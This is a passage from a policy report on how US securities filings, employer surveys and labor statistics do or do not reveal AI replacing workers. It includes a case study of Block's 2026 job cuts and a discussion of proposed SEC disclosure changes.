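In the United States, publicly traded companies also report to their investors, who care about a job cut mainly for what it costs and saves. These filings are public and name the company, and a company that misleads investors risks a lawsuit, so the filings could fill some of the gaps that layoff notices leave. But no SEC rule requires a company to state whether AI replaced any of its workers. Investors learn of AI substitution only if it is large relative to the company's finances, or if executives choose to talk about it.

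### Four rules that could reveal AI substitution

Regulation S-K sets out what listed companies must disclose alongside their financial statements. Three of its items are relevant to job cuts, as is one item of Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events between their regular reports.

| Rule | Where the information appears | What the company must disclose | How AI substitution could show |
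|---|---|---|---|
| Item 101(c), human capital | Annual report (Form 10-K) | Number of employees, and any workforce measures that managers focus on | A fall in headcount |
| Item 303, known trends | Annual and quarterly reports | Trends reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income | Lower labor costs |
| Item 105, risk factors | Annual report, with quarterly updates | The main things that make the shares risky | Warnings about automation or staff cuts |
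| Item 2.05, restructuring | Form 8-K, within four business days of committing to a plan | Cost and timing of the plan, and the circumstances that led to it | Layoffs with large severance costs |

Item 2.05 is the only one of the four that requires a company to explain a particular job cut. It applies only if the plan involves material charges, which for layoffs are mostly severance. An employer that shrinks by attrition pays no severance, so it has nothing to report under Item 2.05.

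Item 303 has the widest reach because it covers savings regardless of how a company achieves them. A company that leaves posts empty as AI takes over the work would have to discuss the savings if they made a material difference to its income. But it could satisfy the rule by attributing higher profits to "lower personnel costs" without explaining why it needed fewer people.

The newest disclosure item covers human capital. Before the rule changed in 2020, companies had to disclose only one thing about their workforce, the number of people they employed, according to *Discussing Human Capital*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's survey of how companies responded to the change. The SEC then added a description of the company's "human capital resources" but did not define the term. The rule, in the SEC's *Subpart 229.100*, requires the information only to the extent that it is material to an understanding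 of the business as a whole.

### Why materiality leaves out most job cuts

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions about buying and selling shares. The test sets no fixed percentage. Accountants often start from 5 percent of profit, but the SEC's staff has warned them since 1999 not to rely on that figure alone, because a smaller item can matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

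Suppose the site with 1,200 workers belongs to a company that employs 60,000 people and makes a profit of $3 billion a year. The company replaces 300 of the site's workers with AI systems. If each job cost $80,000 a year, it saves $24 million a year, or 0.8 percent of its profit. Severance of $30,000 each comes to $9 million, or 0.3 percent. Its headcount falls by 0.5 percent, a smaller change than many companies see in an ordinary year. The company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to tell investors, even though it has cut a quarter of the jobs at the site.

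The same 300 jobs would probably be material to a company with 1,500 employees. Under a materiality test, smaller listed companies therefore tend to disclose substitution before the largest ones, which can replace the most people without disclosing it. A large company could also replace 300 people at each of several sites over several years without any single step being material.

Hiring cuts are even smaller. In Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, the reduction in hiring was under 0.2 percent of the average firm's workforce each quarter, which would become material only if it continued for years.

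### What the headcount leaves out

Even when a company reports a fall in its headcount, the figure reveals little about who left or why:

- **Occupation.** A company that replaces 500 customer service agents and hires 500 engineers reports no change.
- **Country.** Companies do not have to divide their staff between the United States and elsewhere, so moving work abroad can look the same as automating it.
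- **Departures and hires.** The year-end total combines dismissals, resignations, new hires, and staff who came or went when the company bought or sold a business.
- **Unfilled posts.** No item requires the number of vacancies, or of posts the company has decided not to fill.
- **Contractors.** A company need not count the freelancers and outsourced staff whose work it gives to an AI system.

Private companies do not file annual reports with the SEC unless they have registered securities, such as publicly traded bonds. A private equity firm could buy a call-center company and replace most of its staff with AI without the change appearing in any securities filing.

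SEC staff can ask a company for more detail than its filing gives. The law firm Shearman & Sterling reproduces letters in which staff asked companies to describe their human capital in more detail, and in one case asked for the number of contractors and consultants. But staff review filings to check compliance with existing rules, so they could not use these letters to collect the same figures from every company.

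The SEC already requires more detailed workforce data from foreign companies than from American ones. A foreign company that files its annual report on Form 20-F must give its number of employees for each of the past three years and, if possible, break it down by main activity and location. A German software company listed in New York may therefore disclose how many support staff it has in each region, while an American competitor gives one worldwide total.

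A change in accounting rules may help more than any of the SEC's items. In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to show how much of each main expense line is employee pay. As adopted, it applies to fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, so most companies would first report the figures in early 2028. If a company's customer support costs held steady while the pay within them halved, analysts would have reason to ask what had replaced the staff. The figures would reflect attrition, slower hiring and shorter hours, none of which produce a layoff notice. But outsourcing would also lower the pay figure, and the rule does not require companies to list AI spending separately.

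### How often annual reports mention AI

Researchers have counted AI statements in annual reports, mostly in the risk factors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. The Conference Board, a business research group, found a steeper rise among the large companies in the S&P 500, reporting in 2025 that 72 percent disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 percent in 2023.

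Neither figure provides much information about jobs. Companies write risk factors about what could go wrong for shareholders. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that legal and competitive risks were the most common and that many of the disclosures were generic. A company that doesn't use AI can still warn that rivals may adopt it faster, and a company that has successfully replaced a whole department with AI may see no risk to report.

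Counting AI mentions in the human capital section would be more useful, particularly if researchers compared the count with changes in headcount. But companies choose what to include there, and managers who see AI as a way to "empower" staff have more reason to mention it than managers who are using it to shrink the workforce.

### Block's explanations for cutting 4,000 jobs

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on February 26, 2026, that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. The cut was clearly material, since the company expected it to cost $450 million to $500 million, more than a quarter of its 2025 operating income of $1.71 billion. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cut to AI more directly than almost any other executive has. Block's securities filings should therefore be among the most likely to reveal AI substitution.

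The company gave its reasons in several places:

| Where | Reason for the cut |
|---|---|
| Item 2.05 of Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) | To "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities" |
| Dorsey's letter to shareholders, attached to the same form | AI tools let a "significantly smaller team" do more and do it better |
| Human capital section of Block's *Form 10-K* | The same wording as Item 2.05 |
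| Management's discussion in the 10-K | The same wording, followed by a list of ways to become more efficient that includes "AI automation" |
| Dorsey's post on X, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams"; the business was not in trouble |

In the two sections meant for workforce matters, Block used a phrase that could describe almost any reorganization. Item 2.05 requires a company to disclose the circumstances that led to a plan, and Block met that requirement, or believed it had, without naming AI. This was hardly concealment, since the AI explanation was a few pages away in the attached letter. But anyone searching thousands of filings for AI-related restructuring under Item 2.05 would have missed one of the clearest cases of the year.

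Block "furnished" the letter to the SEC instead of filing it, which protects the company from a form of liability that applies only to filed documents. The general ban on securities fraud still covers both the letter and Dorsey's post on X.

The most informative sentence in the filed documents is in management's discussion. In it, Block said it planned to stay at its smaller size and seek further efficiency through AI automation, a narrower scope, performance management and merging duplicate teams. Only the first is AI substitution. Block did not indicate how much it expected from each, but it was more candid about competing causes there than in the letter.

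The 10-K also shows how little investors can learn from the headcount figure. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, of whom 2,472 worked outside the United States. The company used temporary employees and consultants as well, but did not say how many. It did not disclose how many of the 4,000 job losses would be in the United States, or whether it was cutting engineers, support staff or managers. Dorsey wrote in his letter that some people were "entering into consultation", which suggests that some of the cuts were in countries where employers must consult staff before layoffs.

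Whether AI replaced these workers is still disputed. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, argued that it had in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). She cited a 40 percent gain in output per engineer since September from AI coding tools, and a risk model that used to take a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time. Critics replied that Block had simply hired too many people. Dorsey acknowledged over-hiring during the pandemic, partly because Square and Cash App had separate organizations, but said the company had corrected that structure in 2024 and that over-hiring did not explain everything.

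Ahuja answered the critics by citing gross profit per employee. It stayed near $500,000 while Block grew from a few thousand people to about 13,000, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026, but that figure does not support her argument, because the cut itself produces most of the increase. Block forecast 18 percent growth in gross profit for 2026, which would be about $1.2 million per employee at its 2025 headcount and about $2 million with 6,000 employees. The earlier gains are better evidence, but trimming an overgrown staff would also raise profit per employee, even without AI.

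There are two other reasons to doubt that AI fully explains the job cuts. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term, so AI had not taken over all the work of those who left. And three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, with up to 10 percent of the workforce at risk, so some of the people who left in February might have lost their jobs anyway.

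AI probably contributed to Block's cut of 4,000 jobs, since the company had already used its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. The filings give no basis for estimating how many of those jobs AI replaced.

### The SEC's cases against misleading AI claims

The SEC can penalize a company for misleading investors about AI even though no rule specifically requires AI disclosure. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI.

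Two later cases are closer to AI substitution. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to restaurants, told investors that its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he told investors AI was handling purchases that overseas contractors were completing. Nate was a private company, but the ban on fraud also covers private fundraising.

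In both cases, investors were allegedly told that AI was doing work that people actually did. An executive who falsely blames AI for layoffs makes a similar claim, but it would be much harder to disprove. The SEC could check Presto's claim by counting orders. To disprove Dorsey's explanation, it would have to establish what the remaining staff and the AI tools did after 4,000 people left, and what Block would have done without the tools. Vaguer statements, such as Visa's that AI would reshape work, carry even less legal risk.

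The SEC would also have to show that the AI explanation mattered to investors. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Block's shares rose more than 20 percent before trading opened the next day. But the company had also reported strong results and raised its profit forecast, and investors might have welcomed a 40 percent cut whatever the reason.

Companies that don't mention AI face less legal risk. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue a company for fraud for omitting a trend that Item 303 required it to disclose, unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The SEC can still enforce Item 303, but it would first have to learn of the trend. A company unsure how much of a job cut to attribute to AI is safest citing "strategic priorities."

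### Proposals to change what companies disclose

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, voted on December 4, 2025, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in companies' disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report on how they use it. The draft recommendation covered AI's effects on internal operations and on customers, but only "if material" (PLI, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure*, 2025).

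The committee proposed fitting the guidance into existing items, including 101 and 303 (*SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025). Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* lists workforce impacts among the subjects the guidance would cover. Under the proposal, a company in Block's position might have had to discuss AI in the filed part of its report, but the company that replaced 300 of its 60,000 workers would still have had nothing to report.

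The recommendation does not bind the SEC, and the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, showed little interest in it. According to Nelson Mullins, he argued that the SEC's existing principles-based rules, which leave companies to judge what is important, already inform investors about AI's effects. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on corporate liability, described the recommendation as unlikely to lead to rules or guidance but useful as a model for companies that want to disclose more.

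Since then the SEC has moved toward requiring less. In January, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) invited comments by April 13 on revising the whole regulation so that companies would no longer have to disclose immaterial information. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) listed the human capital item among those the SEC might reconsider. If the SEC removed that item, even disclosing annual headcount could become voluntary.

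The SEC proposed several specific changes later in the year:

- **Reporting twice a year.** In May it proposed letting companies file a semiannual report on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly reports, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The new form would have the same content as the quarterly one but cover six months, as Paul, Weiss (2026) explains.
- **Lighter rules for smaller companies.** A second proposal in May would put about 81 percent of public companies in a category with fewer duties, according to the CHRO Association (2026), which represents human resources chiefs.
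- **Shareholder proposals.** In September it proposed to rescind the rule that requires companies to put shareholders' proposals to a vote at annual meetings, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.
- **Executive pay.** In November it proposed to simplify pay disclosures, including the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the median employee, according to the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026).

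Semiannual reporting would have a limited effect on tracking job cuts, because quarterly reports don't have to include headcount and companies would still have to report a material restructuring within four business days. But investors would lose detail on the consequences of the cuts. Block's *Form 10-Q* (2026) showed an operating loss of $172 million for the first quarter, compared with a profit of $329 million a year earlier. Severance was not the only cause, since losses on loans and transactions had risen by $330 million. A six-month report would have combined the results for the quarter of the cut with those for the next quarter.

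Ending the shareholder proposal rule could matter more, because investors have used it to ask about AI and jobs. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on the company's use of AI, partly because of the risk of mass layoffs. The proposal failed but won more than a third of the votes. Without the rule, state law would decide whether companies had to publish such proposals, and no state currently requires it.

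The pay ratio offers an indirect clue to substitution. Replacing several thousand low-paid call-center staff with AI raises the median employee's pay, even if nobody gets a raise. If the SEC adopts its proposed changes to compensation disclosure, companies would still have to disclose the ratio for some time. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) estimates that most companies would not have to follow the changes until their 2029 proxy statements if the SEC adopts them in 2027.

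### Whether to require workforce figures

The SEC last debated mandatory workforce figures when it wrote the human capital rule, which it approved in August 2020 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy, recounts that one of the dissenting commissioners would have supported the rule if it had required a few figures that companies already keep, such as full-time and part-time staff, workforce costs and turnover. In 2022 the SEC had more prescriptive rules on its agenda but had not published a proposal, according to the Securities Law Blog (2022). In 2023 the Investor Advisory Committee asked the SEC to require disclosure of turnover, total workforce cost, and headcount divided into full-time, part-time and contingent workers.

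Supporters of such rules argue that investors cannot compare companies that each choose their own measures. This matters to shareholders as well as workers. At Block, Ahuja asked investors to judge the company by gross profit per employee, but without figures for contractors, occupations or departures, they could not check whether the gains came from AI, outsourcing or earlier over-hiring. Most large companies should be able to provide those figures at modest cost, because they need much of the same information to run their payrolls.

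Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman in 2020, argued that fixed metrics would not capture the differences between companies. High turnover means something different at a restaurant chain than at a law firm, and a company that relies on franchises may employ few of the people who work under its name. Atkins worries about the volume of disclosure and has quoted Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning in *TSC Industries* about burying shareholders in "an avalanche" of immaterial information, according to Big Law Reporter's *SEC seeks feedback on proposed changes to company disclosure requirements*. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, objects to using securities disclosure for policy goals unrelated to protecting investors.

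That last objection is strongest when the goal is to track AI's effect on jobs. A job cut that does not matter to investors is outside the SEC's purpose. If the agency required every listed company to report small cuts, it would be collecting labor statistics that leave out most private companies. Members of Congress have proposed having public companies report to the Department of Labor instead.

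The objection is weaker against basic workforce figures, which investors themselves have asked for. The SEC already requires foreign companies to report some of these figures on Form 20-F, which is also hard to reconcile with the objection. Turnover and headcount by occupation would not show why a company had cut jobs. But if a company reported that its support staff had fallen by a third over two years and that it had dismissed few of them, investors and officials would at least know that it had stopped replacing people who left.

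## Official surveys of employers

Official surveys, unlike layoff notices and securities filings, do not identify the companies that answer them, so managers have little reason to hide AI's role or exaggerate it for investors.

### How many firms use AI

The broadest regular measure of AI use comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Every year the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives the questions every 12 weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary, and the sample leaves out farms, railroads, government bodies and a few other groups.

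The Census Bureau has reworded its main AI question twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early results, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in wording. The later results come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census figures by the consultant Kent Applied.

| Collected | What the bureau asked about the previous two weeks | Firms answering yes |
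|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to fall 2025 | "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | Use of AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From October 19, 2026 | Use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

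Under the first wording, a plumbing company that used a chatbot only for its advertising could truthfully answer no. The jump in November 2025 therefore came mostly from the new question. The bureau adopted the "Super Intelligence" wording because of an executive order. The new term seems to have confused few respondents so far, since the 0.4-point dip that followed is smaller than some earlier changes between surveys.

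The share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers employed at those firms, because large companies use AI more. Willison's averages for the six surveys to early October 2026 put AI use at 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when they weighted firms by employment.

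Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who is surveyed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from late 2025. Adoption was about 18 percent in BTOS and 78 percent in a survey of senior business leaders, while 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

### Whether AI changed the number of employees

The Census Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to BTOS, from December 2023 to February 2024 and from November 2025 to February 2026. Both times it asked firms whether using AI had raised, lowered or not changed their number of employees over the previous half-year. In the first round, 2.8 percent of firms said AI had increased employment and 2.6 percent said it had decreased it, according to Tabarrok. In the second, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change.

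Those percentages appear to cover only firms that use AI, since other firms skip the question in a draft of the questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Core with Supplemental AI Content* (2024). If 18 percent of firms use AI and 2 percent of those cut jobs because of it, the firms cutting jobs make up about 0.4 percent of all employers. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those asked, responded during the second round. The estimate of job cuts therefore probably rests on answers from a few hundred firms.

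AI has taken over tasks more often than it has changed headcount. In an earlier paper on the first round, Bonney and colleagues found that about 27 percent of AI users had replaced some worker tasks, while only about 5 percent reported any change in employment. Tabarrok puts the share replacing tasks in the second round at 10 percent. The share probably fell because the bureau was by then counting AI use in any business function, which brought in many light users, and not because firms had handed work back to people. In the second round, 64 percent of users had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent.

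Job cuts seem more closely linked to how a firm uses AI than to whether it uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report job cuts. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the researchers accounted for those two factors. These findings are correlations, and a firm already planning to shrink might also invest more in AI.

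In September 2026, the Census Bureau sought comments on moving the headcount question into the regular survey and adding a question on how AI affects new employees, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The new question, which only firms that report using AI would answer, could capture some of the slower hiring that layoff notices miss.

The bureau also runs the Annual Business Survey, which businesses must answer by law. The 2023 edition asked businesses how new technology, including AI and robots, had affected the number and skills of their workers. They most often reported no change in the number (Census Bureau, 2025). The answers cover 2022, and ChatGPT was released only that November, so they serve as a baseline from before generative AI.

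### What firms tell the Federal Reserve Banks

The New York Fed asks firms in its region about layoffs and hiring separately. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 4 percent of service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. No manufacturer reported such layoffs in either year. About 15 percent of the service firms had hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, up from 12 percent.

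TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* presents these results as a hopeful sign, although the share of service firms reporting AI layoffs had risen. It also reports that around 13 percent of service firms had hired more people because of AI. The survey doesn't count the jobs involved, so it doesn't show whether the firms that hired more made up for those that hired fewer.

The New York Fed's question about hiring comes closest to measuring AI substitution without layoffs, because it asks managers to compare their hiring with what they would otherwise have done. A growing firm that took on ten people instead of fifteen could truthfully report that it had hired fewer because of AI. The same manager might well answer "did not change" when the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment, since nobody had left. This could explain part of the gap between the New York Fed's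 15 percent and the 2 percent in BTOS, though the two surveys also cover different regions and industries.

Other Reserve Banks have used different questions. In a Dallas Fed survey, 10 percent of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports that St. Louis Fed researchers concluded that AI lets firms "do more with the same workforce". That phrase could describe a firm that chose not to lay off workers or one that would otherwise have hired more.

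The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent saw no effect from AI on their firm's employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

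| Survey | Question about jobs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS supplement, winter 2025–26 | AI's effect on total employment in the last six months | 2.0% decreased, 2.3% increased |
| Annual Business Survey, 2022 data | Effect of new technology on the number of workers | Most often no change |
| New York Fed, August 2026, service firms using AI | Workforce changes made because of AI | 4% laid off workers, 15% hired fewer, about 13% hired more |
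| Dallas Fed, reported in 2025 | AI's effect on the need for workers | 10% needed fewer |
| Atlanta Fed and partners, winter 2025–26 | AI's effect on the firm's employment, past and expected | Over 90% no effect so far; 0.7% cut expected in three years |

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expected use in BTOS with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

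Employers have been worse at predicting AI's effect on jobs. In the first BTOS supplement, about 5 percent of AI users reported a change in employment, and firms' forecasts implied that 12 percent would in the near future. Two years later, the share reporting a change was a little over 4 percent, though of a wider group of users. In 2025, 13 percent of the service firms surveyed by the New York Fed expected AI layoffs within six months, but a year later only 4 percent reported any. Executives' forecast of a 0.7 percent cut therefore shows what they are planning for, but it is not a reliable estimate of job losses.

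### What firms' answers leave out

None of these surveys counts the jobs AI has replaced. If Block, which cut about 4,000 jobs, and a dentist who did not replace a departing receptionist both reported a decrease, BTOS would count each as one firm.

Weighting firms by employment helps only partly. Suppose an economy has 990 firms with 10 workers each and ten firms with 5,000 each, and only the ten large ones cut jobs because of AI. The share of firms cutting jobs is then 1 percent unweighted and more than 80 percent weighted by employment. Neither figure shows how many jobs were lost, which could be 50 or 20,000. Tabarrok reports that the BTOS results on employment are essentially the same whether or not firms are weighted by employment. This is evidence that large firms were not cutting jobs because of AI much more often than small ones, at least up to February 2026.

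A firm's total employment can also stay the same while the jobs within it change. A company that replaces 50 support agents with a chatbot and hires 50 salespeople could answer that AI did not change its total employment. In Raymond and Dillon's study, Copilot's effect on hiring was too small to show up in the average firm's headcount within a year, so managers there could honestly have reported no change.

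The person who fills in the survey may not know how the firm uses AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) notes that software can contain AI without its users realizing it. Bonney and colleagues found employees using AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it. Most respondents in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers, who should know the hiring budget but may not know why one team left a post empty. Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect employment. US employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years.

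Some employers affected by AI never answer the BTOS question about its effect on employment. A call-center firm that lost its main client to a chatbot would skip the question if it doesn't use AI itself. If the firm closes and reports this to the Census Bureau, the bureau removes it from the sample. The bureau adjusts its estimates for differences in response by state, industry and size, but it can't tell whether firms that have just cut jobs are less likely to reply.

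A small average effect can also hide large effects at a few firms. If nine of ten equally large firms cut nobody and the tenth cuts 7 percent of its staff, the average cut is the 0.7 percent that executives expect.

A finding of no effect does not necessarily rule out a large one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, used CPS data to test whether employers could have turned all the time workers save with generative AI into lower employment. Workers report saving roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they use it. One of the two main comparisons could not rule out this extreme case, because the data allowed a loss of up to 0.39 for each hour of AI use. The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation.

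Researchers can check firms' answers against their hiring. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, combined BTOS with online job postings collected by Lightcast. They found no evidence that firms or industries with more AI use had reduced their postings. But they counted all postings together, so a firm that replaced postings for junior analysts with postings for engineers would show no decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026) analyzes government records of actual hires and finds a sharp fall in hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in the industries and states most exposed to AI.

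At a hearing in July 2026, senators discussed a bill to add AI questions to federal surveys. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged Congress to link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Linking would reveal more than new questions alone, because it would show how hiring changed at firms that adopted AI compared with similar firms that did not.

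### Why JOLTS records only a quit

JOLTS, a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, counts hires and departures but not the reasons for them. Suppose 20 claims handlers quit an insurer in a year. The insurer reports 20 quits either way, along with 20 hires if it replaces them all and no hires if AI takes over their work.

The workers left by choice before the employer decided not to replace them, so their departures are ordinary quits. The empty posts don't count as job openings, because JOLTS includes a post only if the employer is actively recruiting for it. The only sign of substitution is 20 missing hires, and an insurer that stopped hiring because it had lost customers would report the same figures.

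If an industry's hires fell further behind its quits over a long period, that would still be worth investigating. But the bureau publishes JOLTS by industry, not by occupation, so a shortfall in hiring claims handlers would be hidden in the total for all insurance jobs.

### The Mass Layoff Statistics program

Until 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected reasons for large layoffs through its Mass Layoff Statistics program. State officials called an employer after a wave of at least 50 unemployment benefit claims from one workplace. If the layoffs had lasted at least 31 days, the officials asked for the reasons and whether the employer expected to recall anyone. GAO used the program's data to measure the reach of the WARN Act.

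Officials contacted employers after the claims came in, so employers did not have to work out whether a notice law applied to them or remember to file anything. An employer that had ignored the WARN Act could still appear in the figures.

Employers could cite "automation/technological advances" as the reason for a layoff, but they rarely did. In one quarter they attributed three extended layoffs, covering 513 workers, to that cause and 30, covering 5,102 workers, to financial difficulty. In another quarter the bureau withheld the automation figures.

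These low numbers make New York's blank automation boxes less surprising, since employers seldom blamed technology for large layoffs even when they answered confidentially. That may be because companies often introduce machines gradually and shrink their staff through attrition, which produces no wave of benefit claims. An employer that automated to cut costs could also have reported financial difficulty as the reason for its layoffs.

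The mass layoff program closed because of budget cuts. It had lost its funding once before, in the early 1990s, and resumed collecting data in April 1995. It stopped again at the end of 2002, when the Labor Department's training agency ended its support and the bureau could find no other money, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2003). The bureau later revived it. In March 2013, automatic federal spending cuts required the bureau to save more than $30 million, or 5 percent of its budget, by the end of September. It eliminated two programs, including this one, to protect its core work, according to the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Mass Layoffs Data Discontinued* (2013), and scheduled the last mass layoff release for June 21.

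States still process the benefit claims that triggered the calls, so the bureau could restart the program without asking employers to file a new form. It could also compare new answers with nearly two decades of earlier ones. A revived program would need to ask about AI separately from other technology and let employers name more than one cause. Its threshold of 50 claims would still leave out small layoffs, and lowering it would require state staff to make many more calls.

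## Household surveys, payroll data and unemployment-insurance records

Managers may not know or admit that AI has reduced their hiring, but a fall in hiring still affects records about workers. A graduate who can't find a first office job may answer a household survey, and an employer that hires fewer people reports fewer new names to the state. These records cover attrition and slower hiring, which layoff notices miss, and they have produced the best evidence so far that AI is affecting jobs. However, most of them describe groups of workers and leave out the employers.

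### What the Current Population Survey asks

Census Bureau interviewers contact roughly 60,000 households a month for the Current Population Survey (CPS). They ask whether each adult worked in a particular week, for how many hours and in what occupation, and whether people without jobs are looking for one. Each household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more, so researchers can follow the same people from month to month and calculate how many found or lost work.

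The interviewers do not ask whether AI contributed to a job loss. In early 2026, nine senators from both parties urged the statistical agencies to add AI questions to the CPS and other surveys, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI's Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026). Such questions could measure how people use AI at work, but they would reveal less about job losses, because dismissed workers often know only what their employer told them, and rejected applicants seldom learn whether the employer had cut its hiring.

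The CPS is also poorly suited to tracking how AI affects people starting their careers. It classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never worked has no occupation and no AI exposure score. A graduate who wanted to be an insurance analyst and now works in a café counts as employed, in an occupation with low exposure. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the unemployment rate in exposed occupations could stay flat while fewer people enter them.

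Every two years, the bureau adds the Displaced Worker Supplement, which researchers have used to study layoff notice. Interviewers ask adults whether they lost a job in the past three years because their workplace closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. They also ask about written notice and about pay in the old and new jobs. A support agent replaced by a chatbot would probably report an abolished position, but so would someone whose team had merged with another. The supplement does not cover people who resigned or were never hired.

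The supplement is also slow. If it keeps to its usual schedule, someone who lost a job in February 2026 will not be asked about it until January 2028. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its main figures on people who had held the lost job for at least three years, which excludes many entry-level workers.

### Wage records and benefit claims

Unemployment-insurance records consist of the wage records that employers file every quarter and the benefit claims that workers file when they lose their jobs. The wage records cover nearly all employees, but in most states they do not include occupation, hours or reason for leaving. Claims contain more information about each person but cover far fewer people.

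| Public record | Occupation | Employer | Reason the job ended | People never hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Yes | Not published | Whether the person lost or left the job | Yes, if they are looking for work |
| Displaced Worker Supplement | Yes | Not published | Closure, lack of work or abolished position | No |
| Wage records | Not in most states | Known to the state | No | Only as missing new names |
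| Benefit claims | Reported by the worker | Known to the state | Job loss, with no AI category | No |

If 300 of a site's 1,200 workers leave over 15 months and the employer replaces none of them, the employer owes no layoff notice, and the workers who resigned usually cannot claim benefits. The state's wage records would still list about 300 fewer names after five quarters, and almost no new ones. No other public record both identifies the employer and captures such a decline. But the wage records would look the same if the employer had lost customers or moved the work to another country.

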